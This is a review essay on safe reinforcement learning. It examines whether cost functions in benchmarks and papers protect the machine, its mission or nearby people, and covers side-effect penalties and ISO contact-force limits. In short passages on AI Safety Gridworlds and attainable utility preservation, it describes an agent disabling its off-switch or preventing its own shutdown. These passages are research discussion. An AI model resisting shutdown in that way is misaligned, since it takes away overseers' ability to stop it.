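Because the reward also includes the turbine's output, high output can offset heavy humming. With a humming of 8, the reward is about −1.5 at a fuel level of 0.5, which counts as fatal, but +0.8 at a fuel level of 0.9, which does not. The look-ahead identifies the second state as supercritical, because even if the agent cuts the fuel at once, the humming rises to 13.6 on the next step and the reward drops to about −4.3. Even so, the definition treats damage as a kind of poor performance, so a turbine with high enough output may shake harder before a transition counts as fatal. In the experiments, the agents explored most of the safe region without a fatal transition, and the policies trained on their data earned at least 97% of the best possible reward.

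Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety without referring to damage at all. Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which means that it can eventually undo any mistake. This is false for a helicopter that has crashed. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that if someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, it can return to its starting state $s_0$ with at least a chosen probability $\delta$:

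$$P\bigl(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \text{ after a recall at time } T\bigr) \ge \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. A way back doesn't help if the agent doesn't know it. Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known, so the algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

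The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each version of the method reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
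| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the rovers with one learned more than twice as much, although people usually expect safety to reduce performance. The requirement helped because it protects the rest of the mission, which a rover stuck in a crater loses even if it is undamaged.

Requiring that the rover can always return to its starting state $s_0$ protects others only if the designer's description of that state includes them. If $s_0$ is only a location, the rover can run over an astronaut, drive back and still count as safe. If $s_0$ includes the astronaut's health, the rover cannot return to it after killing her, so the requirement protects her too. But the requirement would then also forbid drilling a hole in a rock, because the hole is permanent too.

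### Counting targets in 72 papers

These papers could be unrepresentative. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is a more systematic review. It searched six digital libraries for papers from January 2017 to August 2022, found 418, and kept the 72 that proposed or extended a method, tested it in an experiment and appeared in an AI venue. In these papers it identified 178 risk factors, meaning undesirable features of an environment, such as a hole that the agent can fall into. The agent was labelled as the main target of 148 risk factors (83%), and 64 of the 72 papers had at least one that mainly targeted the agent.

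The 83% figure covers both harm to the machine and setbacks to its mission, so it doesn't show how much of safe reinforcement learning protects the machine itself. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues say that a risk targets the agent if it hinders progress towards the agent's goal or physically harms the agent. A car that runs out of fuel therefore gets the same label as a car that hits a wall, although the first car is undamaged.

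Each risk factor also has only one target, so a crash that wrecks a car and injures its passenger has to count as harm to either the car or the passenger.

The label may sometimes record who loses points instead of who gets hurt. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe a constraint as a rule set by the user that affects how the agent interacts with its environment, and they usually give the agent as its target. A rule to stay two metres away from pedestrians could be labelled this way because the agent receives the penalty. Under their definitions, a risk of harming another person should have that person as its target, so it is hard to know how often such rules were mislabelled. Constraints and costs together make up 36 of the 178 factors, enough for any mislabelling to matter.

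Another 43 factors describe uncertainty, such as random slips, starting positions and rewards. A slip may send the agent into a hole, but the slip itself is neither damage nor harm.

Finally, 67 of the factors had no real-world consequences, often because they came from grid worlds or video games. Removing them leaves 111. The published totals don't show exactly how many of these targeted the agent, but only 30 factors in the whole study had some other target, so at least 81 of the 111 (73%) targeted the agent.

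The study therefore gives good evidence for the weaker claim that researchers mostly modelled trouble for the agent. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also sorted the factors into 13 types, and neither a person nor another agent was the most common target of any type. Two types, pollution (6 factors) and risks in managing software projects (14 factors), mostly affected something in the environment.

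Their own scheme has a similar slant. The top level of their severity scale, "fatal", covers both a human's death and the destruction of the agent's vehicle. Designers using their checklist for finding risks decide whether others in the environment are helpful to the task and should be protected, or harmful to it and should be planned around, but a pedestrian on the pavement is usually neither.

### Costs in recent work

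The original motive, protecting the machine, is still common. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a way to train physical robots with fewer accidents, and lists less hardware damage and lower experimental costs for research groups among its benefits. It adds that complete safety also requires hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation.

Two projects on falling humanoid robots are especially clear examples of protecting the machine, although they count damage in the reward instead of in a separate cost. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a program that predicts unavoidable falls with a policy that takes over and minimises damage to the hardware. It reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% and prevented 99.3% of collisions with vulnerable components. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why a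 robot should not simply copy the way people fall. A person will sacrifice an arm to protect the head, but a commercial robot with any broken part has to stop work and wait for repairs, which costs its owner money.

It is harder to tell whose harm the costs represent in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare algorithms. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) has eight simulated tasks, some of which descend from an earlier benchmark called Safety-Gymnasium, and five types of cost. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because the benchmark doesn't specify a victim for most of these types.

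| Constraint | What adds to the cost | What it might protect |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Touching an obstacle or entering a marked zone | The machine, or whatever the hazard represents |
| Velocity | Going faster than a limit | The machine, or anyone in its path |
| Height | Rising above a limit that represents a low ceiling | The machine, or the ceiling |
| Contact | Touching the floor with a restricted foot | An injured leg, or a delicate floor |
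| Boundary | Leaving the permitted area | The machine, or anyone outside |

Some task details suggest that the costs protect the machine. In the Push task, the agent has to push a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. Only the agent's own encounters with hazards have a cost, and the block passes through them freely. If the hazards stood for people, the agent could push the block through a crowd without incurring any cost. The task makes much more sense if the hazards are dangerous to the machine. In Pathway, where a walking robot has to avoid stepping in marked zones, the extra cost for falling over also suggests that the machine is what's being protected.

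It is less clear whom or what the speed limits protect. Tomilin and colleagues set them as a fraction of the speed the same robot reaches without a limit. For the humanoid, this gives 1.41 metres per second at the easiest level and 0.71 at the hardest. The limits depend on how fast the robot can run, not on the speed at which it would injure someone or wear out its joints.

An algorithm counts as safe on a task if its total cost per run averages less than 25. At the easiest level of the height and pathway tasks, even an algorithm that ignores costs meets this standard. The limit is harder to meet on other tasks. In one navigation run, an algorithm that took costs into account steered around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for one that drove through them.

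Such abstract costs are defensible because CRAX is meant to compare algorithms, and an algorithm that can keep an arbitrary number below 25 can probably do the same with a number that counts injuries. Tomilin and colleagues mention unpredictable pedestrians and nuclear reactors when they explain why users may want to change the threshold. But none of the eight tasks includes a pedestrian, so a good score is evidence about how well the algorithm stays within a limit, not about anyone's safety.

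A recent drone project shows what such a cost looks like in an application. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, name inspection, environmental monitoring and rescue as uses for their drone. At each step its cost is

$$C = I_{\text{collision}} + w \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\min})}{d_{\text{safe}}}$$

The first term is 1 if the drone hits something or badly breaches the area's boundary. The second, weighted by $w$, applies when the nearest obstacle is closer than a safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$, and it grows as the gap shrinks. If the safe distance is one metre, passing 25 centimetres from an obstacle adds $0.75w$ to the cost, whether the obstacle is a tree or a person's face.

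The simulated forest contained only cylinders, up to 300 of them in an area 40 metres square. In the densest forest, adding the cost raised the share of flights that reached the target without a collision from 66% to 87%, and starting the training in easier forests raised it further, to 95%. Zhang and colleagues call this share the success rate. It reflects both the drone's safety and its mission, since a flight fails if the drone crashes or never arrives. Combining the two is sensible in a forest of only cylinders, where they rarely conflict.

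### When the drone should take the risk

Suppose an engineer needs a drone to photograph the inside of a cracked factory chimney. The drone sends its pictures by radio, but if it flies in, there is a 10% chance that falling bricks will destroy it before it can send any. Its owner wants at most a 5% chance of losing the drone, and the engineer wants at most a 20% chance of getting no pictures.

If the drone enters with probability $p$, the chance of losing it is $0.1p$ and the chance of getting no pictures is $1 - 0.9p$. The owner's limit requires $p$ to be at most 0.5. The engineer's limit requires $p$ to be at least 0.89. No policy satisfies both, so the constrained problem has no solution unless the owner or the engineer loosens a limit. With only the owner's limit, the drone stays outside at least half the time and the engineer gets no pictures in at least 55% of cases. Calling both limits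 "safety" would hide the disagreement between the owner, who wants to keep the drone, and the engineer, who wants pictures.

A second identical drone would help the engineer much more than the owner. If it goes in whenever the first is lost, the chance of getting no pictures falls to 1%, while the expected loss rises from 0.1 drones to 0.11. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) treats the team's expected reward and the expected number of surviving robots as separate objectives. It allows plans in which one robot bears far more risk of destruction than another, because the robots have no crew.

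*The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) puts the robots' survival in the constraint and the mission in the reward. The robots have to visit as many places as possible, on average, while each keeps at least a set probability of surviving. In the motivating example, delivering aid in disaster or war zones, the people who need protection are represented in the reward, as places that a robot reaches. A stricter survival requirement makes the plan safer as the constraint defines safety, but it can also mean that fewer of these people get food or medicine.

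A mission can also give a reason to protect the machine, but only for as long as it needs the machine. *PRoID* (2026) deals with robots that explore an area and then travel back towards a base to deliver what they find. A robot that breaks down on the way loses its information, so the method multiplies each possible rate of delivery by the probability that the robot survives to deliver. For example, a drone might be able to bring home 60 photographs in 10 minutes or 105 in 15 minutes. The second plan delivers more photographs per minute, 7 compared with 6. But if the chances of survival are 95% for the first plan and 80% for the second, the expected rates are 5.7 and 5.6, so the drone should follow the first plan and go home now.

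If the same drone could transmit its photographs from where it is, it would not need to return to deliver them. The owner would still want it back, and would need a separate cost term to express that. One-way attack drones are the extreme case, because their mission requires their destruction.

### Does a machine that never crashes spare people?

A drone builder may find this distinction a bit pedantic, because a drone that never hits anything also never hits a person, no matter whose safety the engineer had in mind.

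This defence is often correct. A pressure limit in a chemical plant protects both the vessel and the people near it, because the same explosion would harm both. Keeping a helicopter in the air also protects the people below it. The distance cost of Zhang and colleagues may work even better, because it penalises the drone for getting close to an obstacle, before any damage occurs. If the sensors detect people as obstacles, the cost also penalises the drone for approaching them.

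In all these cases, whatever would injure people also raises the machine's cost early enough to protect them. People lose that protection when a danger to them doesn't raise the cost, or raises it too late. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses the sequence from hazard to harm in ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface. It becomes a hazardous situation when a person is exposed to it, and harm may follow. A cost for damage to the machine is the same whether or not anyone is exposed.

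Giving all crashes the same cost doesn't matter if the machine never crashes, but a constrained Markov decision process usually allows some crashes. In the densest simulated forest, about one drone flight in twenty still failed. If a drone is allowed a small number of crashes and they all have the same cost, nothing in the constraint makes them happen over an empty field instead of a playground.

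The defence also fails when the person is more fragile than the machine, like the child in front of the delivery robot. If the cost measures damage to the robot, a stronger casing makes the problem worse, because each collision has a lower cost and the agent has less reason to avoid it. Counting every contact as a collision would fix this for people the robot touches, but not for a cyclist who swerves to avoid the robot and falls, or for someone hit by an object the robot was pushing.

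A person is sometimes the softest thing a falling robot could land on. *SafeFall* protects the robot partly by making the impact last longer and spreading out the force, and landing on a person would do both. There is no sign that the trained robots would try to land on people, but a robot that could see its surroundings, and whose cost function included only damage to its own hardware, would have an incentive to do so.

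The defence is weakest when the machine ought to crash. Suppose a drone starts to lose power beside a river, with a full stadium between it and its base. If it ditches in the river, it is certainly lost. If it flies on, it has a 90% chance of getting home and a 10% chance of falling into the crowd. With a cost of 1 for each crash, ditching has an expected cost of 1 and flying on has an expected cost of 0.1. A delivery mission also favours flying on. So does Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement, because a drone at the bottom of a river can never return. The drone will choose the river only if its designer adds a cost for hitting the crowd that is more than nine times the cost of losing the drone.

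## Costs that protect people and things nearby

A drone's designer can easily think of a stadium full of people, but the designer of an office-cleaning robot will not think of most of the thousands of things the robot works among.

An objective about one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", as Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so if knocking it over saves the robot even a little time, training will favour doing so. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance.

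A side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they want. This suggests a general penalty for changing things, which would cover the vase, the socket and the walls without naming each one.

Such a penalty is hard to define. If it measures how far the room is from its starting state, the robot also has a reason to undo other people's changes, for example by putting back a chair someone has just moved. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing can have drastic effects when the robot is holding a heavy box. Penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings also has odd results. Under one standard measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts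 as only one bit of influence, and the robot could reduce its measured influence by smashing the vase now, because it would no longer have the option to smash it.

Amodei and colleagues also say that side effects are only a proxy for what people care about, which is whether the agent harms the interests of others, so the agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A designer can therefore measure changes to the surroundings or effects on other people, and the two measures can give different results.

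### Water, a box and the missing workers

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test environments for problems like this one, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. In many of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. There is also a second score, the performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures how well it does what the designers actually wanted.

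Three of these worlds put different things at risk. In island navigation, the agent has to cross an island without touching the water, and it receives its distance from the nearest water square as a safety signal. The paper explains that the robot is not waterproof and would break, so this cost protects the machine.

In the side-effects world, a box blocks the short route to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a longer route that pushes it sideways and leaves room to push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Leike and colleagues motivate the world with a robot that should not break vases, scratch furniture or bump into people. But nobody in the grid owns the box or wants it back, so the penalty protects only the ability to undo the move.

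The off-switch world represents a warehouse. The agent crosses it through a narrow corridor, where someone often has to turn it off so that it doesn't collide with other workers, who are "not shown". One square in the corridor halts the agent half the time, and a button elsewhere disables the halting mechanism. The performance function ignores runs in which the agent was halted, so pressing the button only lengthens the route. The grid contains no workers, so no collision can occur. The test is still sensible, because an agent that disables its off-switch would endanger any workers who did exist, but a perfect score would mean the same if the switch had another purpose, such as saving electricity.

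Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on these worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. This was unsurprising, because the reward didn't depend on what happened to the box.

### Preserving what the robot could do

One general remedy is to watch what else the agent could still achieve. A broken vase spoils every goal that involves the vase, and spilled paint spoils every goal that needs a clean floor. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used this idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

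$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

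Suppose the auxiliary goals are carrying the vase to a window, reaching the door and dusting a shelf. If the robot waits for a step, it could still earn 10, 6 and 4 points on them. If it knocks over the vase, the 10 drops to 0 and the others stay the same. The change is 10 out of 20, so at the paper's default of $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is 0.335. The robot will go around the vase if the detour reduces its reward by less than that.

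The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that expects someone to turn it off can achieve much more by preventing the shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

The comparison with doing nothing restarts at every step so that the agent has no incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. For example, a robot might earn reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If its penalty depends on how the world would look had it never acted, the intact vase counts as a side effect, and the robot has an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

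Turner and colleagues tested the method with 30 random auxiliary goals on five gridworlds, two of which involve a person. In one, a person paces across the agent's path. In the other, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should leave it alone. The full method had the best outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary agent had the best outcome in two, and it walked straight into the pacing person. The full method needed a perfect model of the environment, and a version without one failed the off-switch test. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached its goal.

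The agent avoids the pacing person because contact removes the person from the grid. The agent can then no longer reach many arrangements of the world that some of the random goals reward. The penalty protects the person for the same reason it protects the vase. If a collision left the person in place with a broken wrist that the grid did not record, the penalty would be the same as for a harmless touch.

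*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in a much larger world than the five-square grid. It used SafeLife, a video game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Disturbing green cells counts as a side effect, but the reward does not account for this. This time the agent had a single auxiliary goal, which came from a small neural network trained to compress what the agent saw while moving at random.

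| Task | Side effects, relative to an ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

This is an impressive result for one automatically generated goal. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any change from the starting state, disturbed fewer green cells in the last two tasks but also earned less. When new cells appeared at random, it mostly wandered without earning anything.

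All of this measures the agent's own abilities. Turner and colleagues say they "neither assume nor model" another agent in their SafeLife method. They defend the method on the grounds that designers often get the reward wrong at first, and an agent that has kept its options open can still do the right thing once the designers correct the reward. Keeping the agent's options open protects people to the extent that they need the same things the agent does. A factory's owner and its robot both need an intact conveyor belt, but the workers also need things that don't affect the robot's abilities.

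*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) loosens this restriction. It replaces the robot's abilities with any scoring functions the designer chooses, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes by adjusting $\lambda$ during use. The designer then has to find scores that reflect what happens to other people.

### Preserving what other people could do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, score other people's prospects directly. Their agent earns its ordinary reward $r_1$ until its run ends. At the final step, it also receives credit for the state $s'$ in which it leaves the world:

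$$r(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each $V$ describes how well someone who comes afterwards could expect to do from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is correct. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. The designer can replace the average with the prospects of whoever would be worst off. Another version caps $V(s')$ at its value in the starting state, so the agent gets no credit for making people better off than they were.

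In the main experiment, a robot prepares a meal in a shared kitchen, and then someone else tries to use the kitchen. The study compares three agents: one that ignores what comes next, one that preserves its own ability to do future tasks (a simplified version of a method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues), and one that considers the next person's abilities. Each entry gives the robot's extra steps and then the effect on the next person.

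| Scenario | Ignores the future | Preserves its own abilities | Considers the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fridge | 0; task impossible | 1; no effect | 1; no effect |
| Peanut traces | 0; task impossible | 1; task impossible | 2; no effect |
| Salt shaker | 0; task impossible | 1; 1 step slower | 1; no effect |
| Cold oven | 0; no effect | 1; 2 steps faster | 1; 2 steps faster |

The peanut scenario best shows the difference between preserving the robot's own abilities and preserving other people's. A robot that preserves only its own abilities just wipes the counter, because that is all it needs to cook again, but the next cook is allergic to peanuts and still can't use the kitchen. Similarly, a tall robot leaves the salt shaker on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to reach it.

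An agent can also be too considerate. In another experiment, the first of two agents leaves a shared key where the second can find it, which helps the second a lot while the first loses little or nothing. With a higher caring coefficient, the first also hauls building materials for the second, and it loses more from the extra work than the second gains.

An agent can upset someone without touching them. In one example, a garden lies on the shortest route to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a caring coefficient of 0 for the owner, the agent walks through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because the next person would otherwise walk through and the owner's loss of 20 points now counts as 200. The fence spares the owner's feelings but forces the next person to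 take the longer route.

The designer has to supply the owner's 20 points and the cook's allergy, so the kitchen results show what an agent does when it already knows what the next person needs. In a real kitchen, finding that out is the hard part. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that wrong descriptions could make the agent unhelpful or even harmful.

### Limits that come from bodies

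For robot arms that work beside people, engineers can start with how hard a robot can press before it hurts, which is easier to measure than a person's prospects. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on this force in 2016. Many of its figures come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults to find how much force caused pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, review these limits and explain how engineers turn them into a maximum speed.

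The calculation treats a collision as two masses meeting with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, the body part has a mass $m_H$, and the flesh has stiffness $k$. The spring is most compressed when the two masses move at the same speed. If the force at that moment must not exceed the limit $F_{\max}$, the robot's speed before impact can be at most

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

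The factor $F_{\max}^2/2k$ is the energy the flesh can absorb before it hurts, which is 0.49 joules for a hand. If the effective mass is 0.6 kilograms for the hand and 4.3 kilograms for the robot, the robot can safely move at up to about 1.4 metres per second. If the hand is trapped against a table and cannot recoil, its mass is effectively infinite, and the safe speed drops to about 0.5 metres per second. For a trapped face, which has a limit of 0.11 joules, the safe speed is about 0.2 metres per second.

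Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification does not treat the trapped case separately in this formula. It only distinguishes contacts shorter than half a second, for which it allows at least twice the force, from longer ones. Its figures rest on limited data, according to the specification. Zanella and colleagues also raise the more basic question of whether safety means only preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort. A limit at the onset of pain is a fairly cautious answer, and it has the merit, unusual among the costs in this field, of being based on what people reported about their own bodies.

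The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, adopted these contact limits unchanged. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared it with the 2011 edition and found that it newly requires contact forces and pressures to be measured in the finished installation. They also list exclusions from the standard's first part, which include consumer products, medical robots and service robots meant to interact with the public. The standard mostly protects people working in factories, and does not cover a delivery robot on the pavement or a child who runs in front of it.

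Contact force can also be used in training. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot arm to pick small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm. The usual cost of 1 per collision would be useless here because contact is part of the task. Their reward includes a safety term of 50 minus the force on the hand in newtons, where 50 newtons is the limit for comfort. Before weighting, a touch of 10 newtons scores 40 and a blow of 70 newtons scores −20.

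When the reward counted only reaching the object, the simulated robot exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52% of runs. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, and adding further terms for smooth motion and a gentle approach cut it to 0.2%. A Lagrangian method had the same violation rate but completed only 56% of its handovers, compared with 87% for the robot trained with all these terms. For the real robot, Mulkana and colleagues added a shield that scales down any motion with more than 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. In 360 handovers with 12 volunteers, the force stayed below 10 newtons. The volunteers were told to be careful, and some moved their hands a little to help the robot finish.

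### Shields around a moving person

A robot that may touch people gently still has to know when a touch is possible. The obvious approach is to stop before anyone can reach it, but then it spends much of its time standing still. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present a shield called SARA that allows contact as long as it is too weak to injure. Many times a second, it goes through the following steps:

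1. It takes the robot's next planned movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of it.
2. It computes every place that each part of the robot and each part of the person's body could occupy in that time, assuming that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second.
3. If the two regions overlap, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a table, a wall or another part of itself.
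4. It compares the robot's energy with the limit for that body part and that type of contact.
5. If every check succeeds, the robot makes the planned movement. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The energy limits depend heavily on the type of contact. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it is trapped.

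Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks, then simulated a robot moving among them. With SARA, the robot covered 92.6% of the distance it would have covered at full speed. It covered 59.2% with a shield that stopped it at the last moment before contact became possible, and 6.8% with a rule that stopped it whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres. In collision tests with a force sensor, SARA kept every measurement within the limits.

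Its proof assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second and do not move into the robot in a way that hurts them. These assumptions are reasonable at a workbench but poor on a pavement, where a running child moves faster than that.

Engineers have started to use these limits outside the laboratory. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the industrial standard into the robot's controller. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses SARA's limits to check a robot that worked in a factory, and whose peak energy was 0.295 joules, well below the limit for a hand. The check covered hands, arms and torso but not the head, because the robot stayed below 1.2 metres, lower than an average person's head.

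The limit for a face is 0.11 joules, so the robot would have exceeded it. According to the study, reducing the robot's slow-down speed from 70% to about 43% of normal would keep it within the limit. Without that change, the result covers a standing worker but not one who kneels to pick up a screw.

### A man who misses his bus

Suppose a man with a walking stick is on his way to a bus stop when the delivery robot comes towards him fast on a narrow pavement. The robot never touches him, but it frightens him, and he misses his bus because he steps back into a doorway and waits for it to pass.

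He was harmed on the counterfactual account, because he would have caught the bus if the robot had not been there. No contact limit is exceeded, since the force on him is zero. The safety term in *ContactRL* is also zero without contact, however close the robot passes to his face.

A shield that stops the robot before contact is possible would probably frighten him less, because the robot would brake as he came near. But a robot stopped on a narrow pavement would be in his way. He might have to wait for someone to move it, or step into the road, even though the shield's rule would hold throughout. SARA would let the robot creep past him, which would get it out of his way sooner but might alarm him more. We can't tell from the experiments whether it would. Thumm and colleagues made their main recordings while the robot was switched off or standing still, and when they repeated the tasks around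 a moving robot, they measured how far it got, not how people felt about it.

Attainable utility preservation does little better. The man's position may be part of the state, so his step into the doorway could slightly change what the robot can achieve, but he will soon be back on the pavement. His missed bus makes no difference to any goal the robot might pursue. In the gridworld with the pallet, the agent with the penalty did not interfere with a delivery to a person, but neither did the ordinary agent. The test shows that the penalty gave the agent no new reason to get in someone's way. It provides little evidence about delays that come from the task itself.

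*Be Considerate* comes closest to counting the man's delay and fright. If the designer's description of the man includes wanting to catch his bus, a delay that leaves him less likely to catch it when the robot finishes its run reduces the robot's reward. The kitchen experiment measures delay. Fright is harder to count because the formula uses only the final state. If the man has calmed down by the time the robot delivers its parcel, his fright counts only if the state includes a record of it. The method also assumes that other people act after the agent has finished, but the man and the robot use the pavement at the same time.

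A designer who wanted to protect him could add a cost for passing people quickly at close range. The speed and distance would be hard to choose, but the pain study is a good model for doing so. Researchers could drive robots past volunteers at various speeds and note when they flinch or step aside. They would need to choose the volunteers carefully, because a warehouse worker who passes the robot forty times a day will tolerate more than a man with a walking stick who has never seen one.

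## Adding different harms into one number

The designer of a delivery robot could set separate costs for damage to the robot, broken vases, blows to people's hands and fast passes on narrow pavements. Researchers usually combine such costs into one number and cap the total. The robot can then do more harm to one party and still stay under the cap, as long as it does less to another.

### Vases, gremlins and wrong buttons

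The clearest example is Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, citing the need for robots that interact with humans never to injure them while learning. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about at the start of training and could hit someone working nearby. It also explains that in the simulated tasks, doing something unsafe "means running into clutter".

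In each task, a robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box into place. Five kinds of element can add to its cost:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter.
- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects, which it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Wrong buttons are the ones it has no instruction to press.
- Gremlins are moving objects that it should not touch.

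None of these is a person. A gremlin comes closest, because it moves and the robot has to avoid it, but it could equally be another robot. A vase presumably belongs to someone, and hitting a pillar would mostly damage the robot. Pressing the wrong button is a task error that may or may not hurt anyone.

The software keeps these costs apart. At every step it reports a separate cost for each kind of element that has one, plus a combined cost. The combined cost is either the sum of the others or an indicator, which is 1 if any of them is above zero. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues used only the indicator, which is 1 for an unsafe interaction "regardless of source", and a single threshold:

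$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t} c_t\Bigr] \le 25, \qquad c_t = 1 \text{ if anything unsafe happens at step } t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Each run lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot within the limit can spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

An indicator counts two unsafe events at the same step only once, so a robot standing in a hazard can hit gremlins without adding to its cost. A sum would fix this but could count one event twice, because some elements have more than one kind of cost.

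Ray and colleagues justify one of their measures, the average cost per step over all of training, by saying that equal sums of costs "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". This is reasonable when the costs come from the same kind of element, since 25 steps in one hazard are probably about as risky as 25 steps in another. It is much less plausible that pressing 25 wrong buttons is as risky as hitting 25 moving objects.

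Some objects add nothing to the cost when the robot hits them. Level 1 of the Goal task includes a vase like this, and level 1 of the Push task includes a pillar. A robot could hit the vase in every run and still have a perfect safety score. Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, part of the documentation for Safety Gym's successor, shows that the setting "is_constrained" is False for the single vase at level 1 and True for the ten vases at level 2. The level 1 vase may be there for a sensible reason, which is to let the same agent run on both levels. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the robot gets 16 sensor readings for vases at each level.

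### What the scores can mean

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on 18 environments, with three runs of each. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore costs. Two more add a Lagrange multiplier to them, and the fifth is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues had published two years earlier. The published scores compare each algorithm with PPO:

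$$\text{return} = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - 25)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - 25}$$

"Violation" here means the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The cost rate in the last column covers every unsafe step during training, including those within the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
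| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
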